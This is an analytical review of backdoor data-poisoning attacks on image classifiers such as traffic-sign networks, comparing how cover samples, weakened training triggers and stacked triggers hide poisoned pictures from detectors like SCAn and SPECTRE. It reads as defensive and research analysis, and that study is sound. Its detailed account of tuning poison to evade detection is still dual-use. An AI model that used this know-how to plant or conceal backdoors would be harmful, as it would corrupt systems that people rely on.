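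But their traffic-sign network has 512-dimensional representations, and a two-dimensional plot can easily miss the dimension that separates clean samples from payload samples. Suppose there are only three dimensions, and ordinary pictures of a class have a standard deviation of 10 in each of the first two and 1 in the third. Clean and payload samples have the same average in the first two dimensions, but in the third the clean samples average 0 and the payload samples average 6. With equal numbers of both, the total variance in the third dimension is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, compared with 100 in each of the others. Principal component analysis therefore drops the third dimension and the plot shows a single cloud, even though a cut at 3 in that dimension would put 99.9% of the samples on the correct side.

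Clustering can fail in the same way. Activation Clustering's two-cluster algorithm uses plain distances, so in this example it would split the class along the first or second dimension, perhaps into bright and dark pictures. Each cluster would then contain both clean and payload samples.

There is also reason to expect some difference between payload samples and clean target-class samples to survive. Tang and colleagues expected payload samples to look more normal once their representations depended on the sign as well as the trigger, but the sign belongs to the source class. Chen and colleagues had already pointed out that a backdoored network must still distinguish the source class from the target class, and in their plots the payload samples were close to clean source-class samples. If covers make the network rely more on the sign under the post-it, they could even preserve this difference.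 This doesn't prove that the difference survives, since a network could in principle discard it before the last layer.

### SCAn and the variation shared by all classes

Tang and colleagues' own detector, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), avoids the problem in the example by first measuring how much pictures of a class normally vary. It treats the representation of a picture with label $y$ as a sum,

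$$r = \mu_y + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_y$ is the identity of the class and $\varepsilon$ is variation from things like lighting and angle. The main assumption is that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every class. SCAn can then estimate its covariance $S_\varepsilon$ (how much the representations vary in each direction) from a small set of clean pictures from all classes.

For each class, SCAn checks whether two groups fit the representations much better than one. It calculates

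$$J = \sum_r \left[(r-\mu)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu) - (r-\mu_j)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the whole class and $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that contains $r$. The factor $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which pictures normally vary little. In the three-dimensional example, a difference of 6 in the third dimension counts as six standard deviations, while the same difference in the first counts as only 0.6.

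If SCAn finds the true groups in that example, the split lowers the average squared distance by 9. Splitting an uninfected class also lowers it, because two centres always fit at least as well as one, but only by about 0.64 if the class is a single normal cloud. SCAn therefore flags classes whose scores are far above the median.

With the same attack settings on GTSRB, SCAn's false positive rate was 0.15% at 95% detection, or about one wrongly flagged class in every 16 networks, and 0.19% at 99.5% detection. On CIFAR-10 it was 0% at every detection rate tested. Against an ordinary backdoor the rate was 0% on both datasets, so the covers made almost no difference to SCAn. The representations still contained the information that separates payload samples from clean ones, even though the plots didn't show it and Activation Clustering mostly didn't find it.

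SCAn needs only a small amount of clean data. It separated the target class from the others with a clean set equal to 0.3% of the dataset, and in another test it worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean pictures were contaminated. It can also check incoming pictures one at a time, with a false positive rate of 0.32% on GTSRB, but it becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered pictures have arrived. It is weaker against an attacker who uses many triggers, each with a different target class. With eight or more triggers and a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss infected classes.

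Tang and colleagues also tried to evade SCAn by adjusting the trigger step by step, retraining the network each time. After 10,000 rounds and a month of computing, the target class's score had not fallen meaningfully. But they designed both the attack and the detector, so an outside test is stronger evidence.

### The 2022 retest on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues compared TaCT and other existing attacks with their own adaptive attacks, which take covers from every class. For TaCT, they used 150 payload samples and 150 covers, so payload samples made up 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 2% in Tang and colleagues' tests. Fewer payload samples are usually harder to find. TaCT's attack success rate was 96.5% before any clean-up.

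| Detector | Elimination rate | Sacrifice rate | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 62.9% | 4.3% | 96.4% |
| Activation Clustering | 33.1% | 5.4% | 65.2% |
| SCAn | 100% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

SPECTRE, published by Hayase and colleagues in 2021, refines Spectral Signatures. It estimates how the clean samples of a class vary, using statistics that a minority of poisoned samples can't distort much. It then rescales the representations so that clean samples vary about equally in every direction, which makes a small but unusual difference stand out, as the third dimension would in the example above. SCAn works similarly but learns what is normal from clean pictures of all classes.

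Comparing SPECTRE with Spectral Signatures is useful because both removed the same number of pictures from the target class. Qi and colleagues set each to remove 225 pictures, 1.5 times the number of payload samples. Spectral Signatures removed that many from every class and SPECTRE only from the most suspicious one, which explains their different sacrifice rates. In the target class, Spectral Signatures caught about 94 of the 150 payload samples, and SPECTRE caught all of them. The 56 or so that Spectral Signatures missed were enough to keep the backdoor almost fully working. Both detectors had an advantage, since a real defender wouldn't know how many payload samples to expect.

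The 33.1% figure for Activation Clustering is an average of three runs by Qi and colleagues. It probably reflects one run in which the defence found nearly all the payload samples and two in which it found none, rather than a third found each time. The attack success rate after retraining also fits this pattern, because two runs at about 96% and one near zero average to roughly 65%. If so, TaCT made Activation Clustering unreliable but did not make the payload samples impossible to cluster.

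SCAn removed all the poison, but it also removed 4.9% of the clean samples, a larger share than in the original tests and about half as many as a CIFAR-10 class contains. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.8% to 90.8%. Qi and colleagues flagged classes at a lower threshold than Tang and colleagues ($e$ instead of $e^2$), which may explain some of the difference.

TaCT had a silhouette score of 0.287, compared with 0.474 for BadNet, an ordinary attack with a small patch as the trigger. TaCT's payload samples were therefore closer to the clean ones, but the covers may not account for the whole difference because the two attacks used different triggers. Plain blending, which lays a faint image over the entire picture and uses no covers, scored 0.261, slightly lower than TaCT. In this comparison, SCAn removed all of TaCT's payload samples but none of plain blending's. Against SCAn, at least,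 the choice of trigger helped the attacker more than restricting the source class did.

Qi and colleagues also object that the apparent mixing depends on how the victim trains the network. They trained a TaCT network with data augmentation, a standard practice that randomly alters the training pictures, in this case by flipping and cropping them. When they plotted the target class, there was still a clear gap between clean and payload samples. They made the plot with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, whereas Tang and colleagues used another method, and this could account for some of the contrast between their plots. Still, a plot is better evidence of separation than of mixing. Two groups that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in the rest, but a gap between known clean and known payload samples is hard to explain if their representations are the same.

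Augmentation could also change the detection rates a lot, and a defender wouldn't know which setting was better, so Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without it and reported the better result for each detector. The two 100% figures are therefore upper bounds. A defender could train both ways and remove everything detected with either network, but would lose more clean samples. The results also did not hold on GTSRB, where SCAn and SPECTRE both missed TaCT in Qi and colleagues' retest, though they also missed plain blending, which has no covers.

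### Who could still find the backdoor

Restricting the source class hid the backdoor's behaviour much better than it hid the payload samples, so it helped attackers least against defenders who had the training set. The usual victim of data poisoning trains the network and so has this data. They can run SCAn or SPECTRE on it, and on CIFAR-10 both found every payload sample.

The attacker gained more if the victim passed the network on. A company might train a sign classifier on scraped pictures and sell it to a carmaker that never sees the training set. The carmaker could test only how the network behaves, and Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet, all designed for that situation, did badly against TaCT. The carmaker could still check every pair of classes if there were few enough, or run SCAn on incoming pictures, though SCAn would have to process about 50 triggered signs before it could reliably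 recognise the next one.

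## Covers drawn from every class: the adaptive attacks of 2022 and 2023

SCAn and SPECTRE could still find TaCT's payload samples on CIFAR-10. Some other attacks hid their poison in the latent representations, but in those the attacker controlled the whole training process and could write that goal into the loss function. Qi and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls only some of the data could do the same. They dropped the source restriction, so their trigger is meant to work on images of every class except the target, and the covers serve only to reduce latent separability.

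Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) presented the first version of the adaptive attacks in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, used fewer payload samples and had much lower detection rates. The first version is still useful because one of its experiments adds covers to an existing attack and changes nothing else.

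### Random labels

The attack adds the trigger to pictures chosen at random from the training set and then draws a label for each one. If $y$ is the true class and $t$ the target, the new label is

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta, \\ y & \text{with probability } \eta. \end{cases}$$

With $\eta = 0$ this is an ordinary backdoor attack. With $\eta = 0.5$, about half the stop signs with post-its are labelled "speed limit" and the rest stay labelled "stop". Yield signs and warning signs with post-its are split the same way.

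Under TaCT, the network could fit all its training data with a fairly simple rule, that a post-it on a stop sign means speed limit. With random labels, two almost identical stop signs with post-its can have different labels, so no rule based only on the trigger and the picture's class gets both right. To fit both, the network has to use details that happen to differ between the pictures, such as the background or the angle, even though they have nothing to do with why one label changed.

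### Two reasons to expect less separation

Qi and colleagues' first reason is that covers penalise a dominant trigger signal. In an ordinary attack, nothing in the training set discourages the network from treating the trigger as overwhelming evidence for the target class. The margin from the earlier example, the score for the target minus the score for the true class, shows the effect of covers. If every triggered picture has the same margin $m$, the loss is smallest at

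$$m = \log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

Without covers the best margin is infinite, so training keeps pushing the margin up. At $\eta = 0.5$ the best margin is 0, which puts a triggered picture on the decision boundary.

The second reason is that covers prevent the network from fitting the poisoned data from the trigger alone. It must also use the rest of the image, as it does for its main task. Qi and colleagues hoped that this would lead it to represent payload samples and clean samples in similar ways.

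They call these reasons heuristic insights and prove neither. The first is about the network's output, but detectors examine its latent representation, which can change even when the output doesn't. The network in the main experiments, ResNet-20, computes ten class scores from a 64-dimensional representation. The differences between these scores depend on at most nine directions in that space. The trigger could therefore change the representation greatly along the other 55 directions without affecting the predicted class, and the covers would do nothing to remove that change.

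The second reason also has a gap. A network can fit random labels by memorising the pictures one at a time, and it isn't clear why memorising a payload sample would make it look like a clean picture of the target class. Memorisation might only make it look less like the other payload samples. That could confuse a detector that searches for a cluster, but it is a different effect from the one Qi and colleagues describe.

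### Getting the success rate back

Random labels weaken the backdoor. Qi and colleagues expected the attack success rate to fall to about $1-\eta$, since only that share of the triggered training pictures has the target label. In the first version, the trigger was a faint image blended into the pictures. It worked 53.9% of the time with $\eta = 0.5$, compared with 92.3% without covers.

Their remedy was to use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. The victim's detectors examine only the training set, so the attacker can keep the trigger faint there and make it stronger on the pictures meant to activate the backdoor. If the weak trigger leaves a picture near the boundary between two classes, a slightly stronger one can change the network's prediction. Increasing the opacity of the blended image from 20% to 25% at test time raised the success rate to 82.7%.

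They also varied the trigger. Each poisoned training picture carries one of several patterns, and a test picture carries more than one. Suppose clean pictures have a margin of $-4$ and $\eta = 2/3$, so there are two covers for every payload sample. The best margin for a picture with one pattern is then $\log(1/2) \approx -0.69$, so each pattern adds about 3.31. If the effects simply add up, a picture with two patterns has a margin of $-4 + 6.62 = +2.62$, and the network gives the target class a probability of about 93%, compared with one third for a single pattern. So the covers can keep any single pattern from changing the label, while two patterns together still activate the backdoor. Varied patterns should also make the payload samples less alike in the training set.

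The final version has two attacks built this way. Adaptive-Blend uses a blended image with $\eta = 0.5$, applied more weakly to the training pictures than to the test pictures. Adaptive-Patch uses four different patches with $\eta = 2/3$. The drawback for the attacker is that a stronger trigger is easier to notice at test time. In the first version, STRIP, used as a filter on incoming pictures, caught every test picture with two fully opaque patches.

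### Results with 150 payload samples

With 150 payload samples in the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack success rate was 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 97.5% for Adaptive-Patch. Accuracy on clean pictures was 91.6% and 91.9%, almost the same as without poison.

| Attack | Covers | Silhouette score | Payload samples removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT | 150 | 0.287 | 100% |
| Plain blending | 0 | 0.261 | 96.4% |
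| Adaptive-Blend | 150 | 0.107 | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 300 | 0.086 | 0% |

Adaptive-Patch's silhouette score is less than a fifth of BadNet's 0.474. The scores are still above zero, which is roughly the score for a single group split at random. SPECTRE's results change much more than the silhouette scores would suggest. Against Adaptive-Blend, only about ten of the 225 pictures SPECTRE removed were payload samples. Against Adaptive-Patch, none were, so a network retrained on the remaining pictures would again learn from all 150 payload samples.

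These attacks differ from TaCT in both their triggers and their covers, so the table alone doesn't show which difference mattered. Qi and colleagues therefore gave TaCT the same four patches as Adaptive-Patch and the same two covers per payload sample, but kept its source class and cover classes. SPECTRE removed 99.3% of the payload samples, and still removed 90% when there were only 50. Faint or varied triggers are evidently not enough to evade SPECTRE when the covers come from different classes than the payload samples.

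That fits the argument about shortcuts. TaCT's payload samples all show the same kind of object with a trigger on it, so they have a lot in common even after the network has learned to ignore the trigger elsewhere. In the adaptive attacks, the payload samples come from nine classes, and each of those classes also contains covers. But the experiment changed both the sources of the payload samples and the placement of the covers, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from spreading the payload samples over more classes.

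A second comparison changes only the covers. The M-Way attack of Xie and colleagues uses single pixels as separate triggers in training and combines them at test time, so it already has the varied, unequal triggers of Adaptive-Patch. Adding covers lowered its success rate from 87.7% to 73.8%. After cleaning and retraining, the results were:

| Detector used for cleaning | Attack success without covers | Attack success with covers |
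|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 4.7% | 66.6% |
| Activation Clustering | 87.8% | 73.8% |
| SCAn | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| SPECTRE | 2.4% | 62.5% |

Activation Clustering removed nothing, with or without covers. The other three detectors each practically eliminated the attack when it used no covers, but none did when it used them. Adding covers would lower the attack's success rate by 14 percentage points on an undefended network and raise it by about 60 points on one trained on cleaned data.

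Others have reproduced the attack success rates. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) used 150 covers for each attack and measured 83.0% for Adaptive-Blend and 96.8% for Adaptive-Patch. Its defence, which tunes a network after training instead of searching the training set, lowered the rates to 1.4% and 0.3%, which shows that a backdoor can be easy to remove from the network even when it is hard to find in the data.

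### Covers without the other changes

The first version had a simpler Adaptive-Blend, with the same 20% opacity in training and at test time. Its only difference from plain blending was the covers. The first version also had a patch attack similar to Adaptive-Patch, which Qi and colleagues compared with the same patches without covers. In each cell below, the first number is the share of payload samples removed and the second is the attack success rate after retraining:

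| Detector | Blending, no covers | Blending, covers | Patches, no covers | Patches, covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 92.3% | 0 / 53.9% | 0 / 100% | 0 / 97.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 61.6% / 87.5% | 61.3% / 29.8% | 83.1% / 9.5% | 11.3% / 92.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 92.3% / 25.6% | 0% / 54.0% | 86.7% / 3.6% | 43.1% / 95.4% |
| SCAn | 93.3% / 10.6% | 0% / 54.4% | 89.9% / 4.1% | 0.9% / 97.1% |
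| SPECTRE | 96.3% / 8.3% | 95.1% / 2.7% | 99.2% / 3.0% | 22.5% / 71.6% |

With the blended trigger, covers completely defeated Activation Clustering and SCAn, which look for two groups in a class. They made almost no difference to Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, which look for an unusual direction. The payload samples no longer formed a recognisable cluster, but they still had enough in common for SPECTRE to find 95.1% of them. This would be expected if the covers weakened the trigger's influence on the output but left a trace of the trigger elsewhere in the representation.

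Covers helped the patch attack more. Without them, SPECTRE removed nearly every payload sample, even though the patches were varied. With them, it removed 22.5% on average across three runs. In one run it removed 67.6% of the payload samples and the attack's success rate fell to 17.3%, but in the other two it removed none. Activation Clustering removed 43.1% of the payload samples, but it also removed 37% of the clean samples.

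The row for Spectral Signatures shows a weakness of covers. The defence removed about 61% of the payload samples from both blending attacks, which left plain blending almost intact, with a success rate of 87.5%, but cut Adaptive-Blend's to 29.8%. Most of the covers stayed in place, so they came to outnumber the payload samples. If there were equal numbers at the start, 38.7 payload samples remained for every 100 covers, and $38.7/138.7 \approx 28\%$ of the triggered pictures carried the target label, which is very close to the measured success rate. Partial cleaning often achieves little against an ordinary backdoor, but it can substantially weaken one with covers, at least when the attacker doesn't use a stronger trigger at test time.

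The same figure, near 28%, suggests that success follows $1-\eta$ because the network memorises individual triggered pictures and classifies a new one like those it most resembles. A network that always predicted the more common label would have assigned almost no triggered pictures to the target class once the covers were in the majority.

Qi and colleagues counted a defence as evaded if the attack success rate stayed above 20% after retraining. By that standard, their first patch attack evaded all four detectors and the first Adaptive-Blend evaded three. For the final version, they weakened Adaptive-Blend's training trigger and cut the payload samples from about 250 to 150. SPECTRE's elimination rate fell from 95.1% to 6.9%. Both changes probably contributed, since in the final version they claim elimination rates below 30% only for attacks with up to 200 payload samples.

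### The difference that remained

To see how much separation was left, Qi and colleagues fitted a support vector machine to the representations of the target class. A support vector machine finds the flat boundary that best divides two labelled groups, and they gave it the true labels, which a defender wouldn't have. The payload samples were closer to the boundary under the adaptive attacks than under the ordinary ones. For the patch attack, no flat boundary fully divided the two groups.

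In their discussion, they concede that the fitted boundary still shows a difference between poisoned and clean samples, though a much smaller one than before. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could make the two groups completely indistinguishable.

The failure to find a dividing boundary is weaker evidence that the poison is hidden than it may seem. If two bell-shaped groups have centres three standard deviations apart, their tails overlap and no boundary divides them perfectly, but a cut halfway between the centres puts 93% of each group on the correct side. A detector that found this cut would remove most of the poison.

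There is also a reason to be cautious in the other direction. A boundary fitted in 64 dimensions will find some difference even where none exists. With 250 payload samples and 5,000 clean ones drawn from the same distribution, the centres would still appear to be about

$$\sqrt{64\left(\tfrac{1}{250}+\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)} \approx 0.5$$

standard deviations apart in the direction that separates them best. Part of the remaining difference could therefore be an accident of the fit. Fitting the boundary on half the payload samples and checking it on the other half would settle this, and it would give a better idea of what a detector could hope to find.

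Some of the difference may also come from the choice of pictures. *Confidence-driven Sampling for Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that choosing them at random, as most attacks do, makes the poison easier to detect. Its theoretical analysis, also based on a support vector machine in latent space, supports choosing pictures that a separately trained model is unsure about. These start closer to the clean samples of the target class, so the trigger doesn't have to move them as far.

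### Label smoothing as another route to covers

*Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proposed nearly the same labelling rule three months before the first version of Qi and colleagues' paper. An ordinary backdoor makes the network almost 100% sure of the target class, and several detectors rely on that overconfidence. An attack only needs the target class to be the most probable, so Peng and colleagues adapted label smoothing, a training technique that replaces a label such as "stop" with a mixture, say 60% one class and 40% another. An attacker who can supply only ordinary labels can get a similar effect by giving some triggered pictures the target label and letting the others keep their own. The pictures that keep their own labels are cover samples, though Peng and colleagues don't use the term.

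The probability of changing a label depends on the picture. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a clean network gives the target class for the untouched picture, and $\beta$ the probability the attacker wants it to have once the trigger is added. The label then changes with probability

$$p = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Peng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 above the clean network's highest class probability, with a maximum of 0.6. A picture that looks nothing like the target has $\alpha = 0$ and $p = 0.6$, while one that already half resembles it has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$. So for most pictures the rule is close to Qi and colleagues' with $\eta = 0.4$. But the attacker must first train a clean network to estimate $\alpha$, which random labels don't require.

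They recover attack success by stacking triggers. They poison the training set with four triggers, each on 1% of the pictures, and apply several at test time. Their theorem says that with $k$ triggers the expected probability of the target is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\left[1-(1-p)^k\right],$$

which for $\alpha = 0$ and $p = 0.6$ gives 84% with two triggers and 97% with four.

The proof assumes that a stacked picture keeps its true class only if every trigger would have left its label alone. The attacker would label stacked pictures this way, but the training set contains hardly any. Each trigger goes on its own random 1% of the training set, so on CIFAR-10 about five of the 50,000 pictures would carry a given pair and probably none would carry all four. How the network classifies a stacked picture is therefore an empirical question. For Qi and colleagues' patch attack, the same formula with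 $p = 1/3$ and two patches gives 56%, far below the 97.3% they measured in the first version, so the evidence from separate triggers seems to add up faster than the theorem allows.

The experiments supported the general idea. The average probability of the target was often about 50% with one trigger and rose as more were added, and two triggers were usually enough for a workable attack. With all four triggers on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 98.8% for corner patches, 94.3% for a faint wave pattern and 100% for a slight warping of the picture. Ordinary versions that poisoned the same number of pictures reached between 99.4% and 100%. However, the attack altered 4% of the training set, while Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch altered less than 1%.

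Peng and colleagues tested the smoothed attack against STRIP and Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs, with STRIP set to reject 1% of clean pictures, it missed 0.2% of the triggered pictures from ordinary patch attacks and 98.9% of those from the smoothed attack. The CIFAR-10 test shows little, because STRIP already missed 97% or more of the triggered pictures from ordinary attacks. Peng and colleagues don't state how many triggers were active in these tests. The number matters because each extra trigger raises the network's confidence, which STRIP uses to detect triggered pictures.

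Neural Cleanse did better than the summary in Peng and colleagues' paper suggests. It normally flags a class whose anomaly index is above 2. Across three kinds of trigger and four datasets, it would have flagged the target class in seven of the twelve ordinary attacks and in three of the smoothed ones, all of which used corner patches. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the index for patches from 5.75 to 3.93, still well above the threshold. Peng and colleagues did not test any detector that works on latent representations, so we can't tell from their results whether choosing label probabilities for each image hides the payload samples better than Qi and colleagues' coin toss.

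## What more covers cost: the measured trade-off

Covers drawn at random from every class help hide a backdoor, but they also weaken it. Qi and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. They kept Adaptive-Blend's 150 payload samples fixed, raised the number of covers from 0 to 450, and cleaned each training set with SPECTRE, the strongest of their four detectors.

### The cover sweep

| Covers | $\eta$ | Attack success, no cleaning | Payload samples removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after cleaning and retraining |
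|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 0.50 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 0.57 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 250 | 0.63 | 70.4% | 0% | 68.5% |
| 300 | 0.67 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 350 | 0.70 | 60.9% | 0% | 68.7% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 58.0% | 0% | 64.0% |
| 450 | 0.75 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The first 150 covers lowered the attack's success rate by 12.5 percentage points on an undefended network but raised it by about 60 points after cleaning. With 200 or more covers, SPECTRE found no payload samples, so further covers gave no extra protection against it. Success without cleaning fell by another 17.6 points.

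Whether covers help the attacker overall depends on how likely the victim is to clean the data. If the victim runs SPECTRE with probability $p$, 150 covers do better than none when

$$59.9\,p > 12.5\,(1-p),$$

which means $p$ above about 17%. On these figures, covers would be worthwhile even if most victims never filtered their data.

The last column is noisy because each figure averages only three runs. With 200 or more covers, the retrained network learned from the same 150 payload samples as the original, so the two success rates should be about equal. In four of those six rows, the rate was higher after cleaning. Removed covers probably don't explain this, because SPECTRE's sacrifice rate of 0.5% accounts for nearly all of the 225 pictures it removes. The differences range from −7.7 to +7.8 points, average 5.6 in size, and are probably mostly chance, so the peak of 78.2% is poor evidence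 that 200 covers are better than 150 or 250.

SPECTRE removes pictures only from the class it ranks as most suspicious. The target class contained about 5,150 pictures, so removing 225 of them at random would catch six or seven payload samples, or 4.4%. SPECTRE caught none in six settings, so it almost certainly picked the wrong class, and we don't know how well it would have ranked the pictures within the right one. Spectral Signatures, which removes the same number from every class, caught 13.3% of the payload samples at 150 covers, three times the rate expected by chance. A defender could apply SPECTRE's ranking to every class and lose about 4.5% of the clean data, but Qi and colleagues don't report that test.

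Tang and colleagues saw no fall in attack success when they added covers to TaCT, but they tested no more than one cover for every two payload samples. At that ratio, Adaptive-Blend's success had fallen by only about 4 points. TaCT also takes its covers from other classes, so the covers don't directly contradict the payload samples. Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that larger cover sets can still weaken a source-restricted trigger.

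### When the network can't tell payload from cover

A simplified case shows how far success might fall if a network can't tell payload samples from covers at all. The best margin worked out earlier, $\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$, then applies to every triggered picture and gives the target class a probability of $1-\eta$. With equal numbers of covers and payload samples, $\eta = 0.5$ and the two classes tie. With three covers for every payload sample, the target class has a probability of only 25%.

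This probability differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures for which the network ranks the target class highest. If the probability were the same for every picture, the attack would succeed on all of them for $\eta$ below 0.5 and on none above it. In a real network the probability varies from picture to picture, so the success rate should fall more gradually as $\eta$ rises.

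When Qi and colleagues ran Adaptive-Blend with the same trigger strength in training and at test time, the success rate at $\eta = 0.5$ was 52.1%, close to a tie. With the weaker training trigger, it was 76.5% at the same $\eta$ and still 56.5% at $\eta = 0.75$, where the illustration gives the target a probability of 25%. The illustration only covers test pictures that look like the triggered training pictures, and a stronger trigger at test time makes them look different.

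Memorising the training pictures one by one would also give about half, so the 52.1% doesn't prove that the network couldn't distinguish the two kinds of sample. A tie in the output also doesn't mean that the latent representations were mixed, since SPECTRE still removed 28.0% of the payload samples from this version of the attack. A proper test of the illustration would vary $\eta$ while keeping the trigger strength equal.

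After SPECTRE removed that 28.0%, between 38% and 42% of the remaining triggered pictures should have carried the target label, depending on how the removals were spread over the three runs. The retrained network's success rate was lower, at 32.5%. For Adaptive-Patch, where $\eta = 2/3$, a single patch at test time succeeded 25.6% of the time, compared with a predicted 33%.

Peng and colleagues made a more direct check by measuring the probability itself. With one trigger active, it was usually about 50%, whereas their theorem gives 60% for pictures unlike the target class. All three results are somewhat below the prediction, so the formula seems to be a reasonable but only approximate guide to the size of the effect.

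### Covers and weak triggers tested separately

Adaptive-Blend differs from plain blending in two ways. It adds covers, and it puts only part of the trigger image, more faintly, on each training picture. Qi and colleagues tested each change without the other, always with 150 payload samples:

| Covers | Trigger in training | Attack success, no cleaning | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after cleaning |
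|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full strength (plain blending) | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| None | Weaker and partial | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 150 | Full strength | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| 150 | Weaker and partial (Adaptive-Blend) | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Covers hid the poisoned samples from SPECTRE more effectively than weakening the trigger did. Adding covers lowered SPECTRE's elimination rate by 68 points with the full-strength trigger and by 60 with the weaker one, while weakening the trigger lowered it by 29 points without covers and 21 with them. The main benefit of the weaker training trigger was that covers then reduced attack success by 12.5 points instead of 37. After cleaning, attacks that used only covers or only the weaker trigger did much worse than the attack that used both.

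After the first version of Adaptive-Blend, Qi and colleagues reduced the number of payload samples and weakened the trigger. The third row also helps to separate the effects of these two changes. SPECTRE removed 95.1% of the payload samples from the first version. If the setups were otherwise the same, having fewer payload samples accounts for the fall to 28.0%, and the weaker trigger for the rest of the fall.

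The control for Adaptive-Patch used the same patches without covers. Adding covers reduced the share of payload samples removed by SPECTRE from 94.7% to 0%, by SCAn from 92.0% to 0%, and by Spectral Signatures from 62.7% to 10.0%. Activation Clustering detected none of them with or without covers, so its failure against Adaptive-Patch is not evidence that covers work.

The 300 covers lowered the success of this attack only from 100% to 98.8%, although Adaptive-Patch uses twice as many covers per payload sample as Adaptive-Blend. The likely reason is the gap between one faint patch in training and two opaque ones at test time. The cost then reappears if someone checks incoming pictures. Qi and colleagues tried several test triggers against STRIP, set to reject 10% of clean inputs:

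| Test trigger | Attack success | Triggered inputs caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| The first pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% |

No trigger in this table both worked reliably and usually got past the filter. The two columns nearly rise and fall together, as one would expect if STRIP detects the same trigger dominance that makes the attack succeed.

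### Too few payload samples, or too many

The cost of covers also depends on how many payload samples there are. With the ratio of covers to payload samples held fixed, the results for small attacks were:

| Payload samples | Plain blending: success / removed by SPECTRE | Adaptive-Blend: success / removed | Adaptive-Patch: success / removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.7% / 84.0% | 18.1% / 2.0% | 75.1% / 6.0% |
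| 100 | 81.4% / 97.0% | 58.2% / 0% | 83.0% / 0% |
| 150 | 89.0% / 96.4% | 76.5% / 6.9% | 97.5% / 0% |

With 50 payload samples, plain blending still worked fairly well, but Adaptive-Blend mostly failed. The gap between them was 52 points, compared with 23 points at 100 payload samples and 12.5 at 150, so the usual figure of 12.5 points applies only to attacks with 150 payload samples. Using few payload samples isn't enough to hide plain blending from SPECTRE, which removed 84.0% of them even when there were only 50.

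Qi and colleagues also raised the number of payload samples to 1,000 and added covers in proportion. Both attacks became much easier to detect. They attribute this to the trigger pattern becoming so common in the data that the network inevitably learns a strong signal for it, despite the covers.

That may be right, but $\eta$ stayed the same, so the covers opposed the trigger as strongly as before in relative terms. A simpler explanation is that a larger group is easier to find even if each payload sample is hidden equally well. Suppose the payload samples lie three standard deviations from the clean ones in some direction. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the target class, they add $9\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ to a clean variance of 1 in that direction. With 150 payload samples, this adds about 0.25, which could easily be hidden by the natural differences in variance between directions.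 With 1,000, it adds 1.25, more than the clean variance. A detector that looks for unusual variance would therefore detect the larger group more easily. Measuring the distance between the payload and clean samples at both sizes would show how much each explanation contributes.

### Do covers count as poison?

Adaptive-Blend alters 300 pictures and Adaptive-Patch 450, while the ordinary attacks in the main comparison alter 150. Qi and colleagues still consider the comparison fair because every attack has 150 payload samples. They argue that covers aren't malicious here, since they can't create a backdoor by themselves and don't cause latent separation.

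The first reason is correct but not decisive, because the attacker still has to get the covers into the training set, and the attack depends on them. The second reason is plausible but has little direct support, because Qi and colleagues report silhouette scores only for the target class. If 150 covers were spread over ten classes, about 15 of the 5,000 pictures in each class would be covers, which is probably too few for these detectors to detect.

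They did run a control in which the ordinary attacks also altered 300 pictures. In the five attacks this changed, SCAn removed at least 94.7% of the poison and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7%. They acknowledge that this control has the opposite bias, because all 300 pictures are payload samples and a larger group of payload samples is easier to find.

SPECTRE's elimination rate against plain blending was at least 84% with 50, 100, 150 or 300 payload samples. An attacker able to alter 300 pictures therefore couldn't have hidden plain blending from SPECTRE at any of the sizes tested, so Adaptive-Blend's advantage doesn't come simply from altering more pictures. Adaptive-Patch has no matching control with 450 pictures.

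Covers also lower the success rate by more when all altered pictures are counted. On an undefended network, plain blending with 300 payload samples succeeded 95.3% of the time, while Adaptive-Blend with the same total number of altered pictures succeeded 76.5% of the time. This is a drop of 18.8 points, compared with 12.5 when the numbers of payload samples are equal. The larger figure is more relevant if the attacker's difficulty is getting pictures into the dataset, but equal numbers of payload samples make more sense for testing how well a detector can find a given group of mislabelled pictures.

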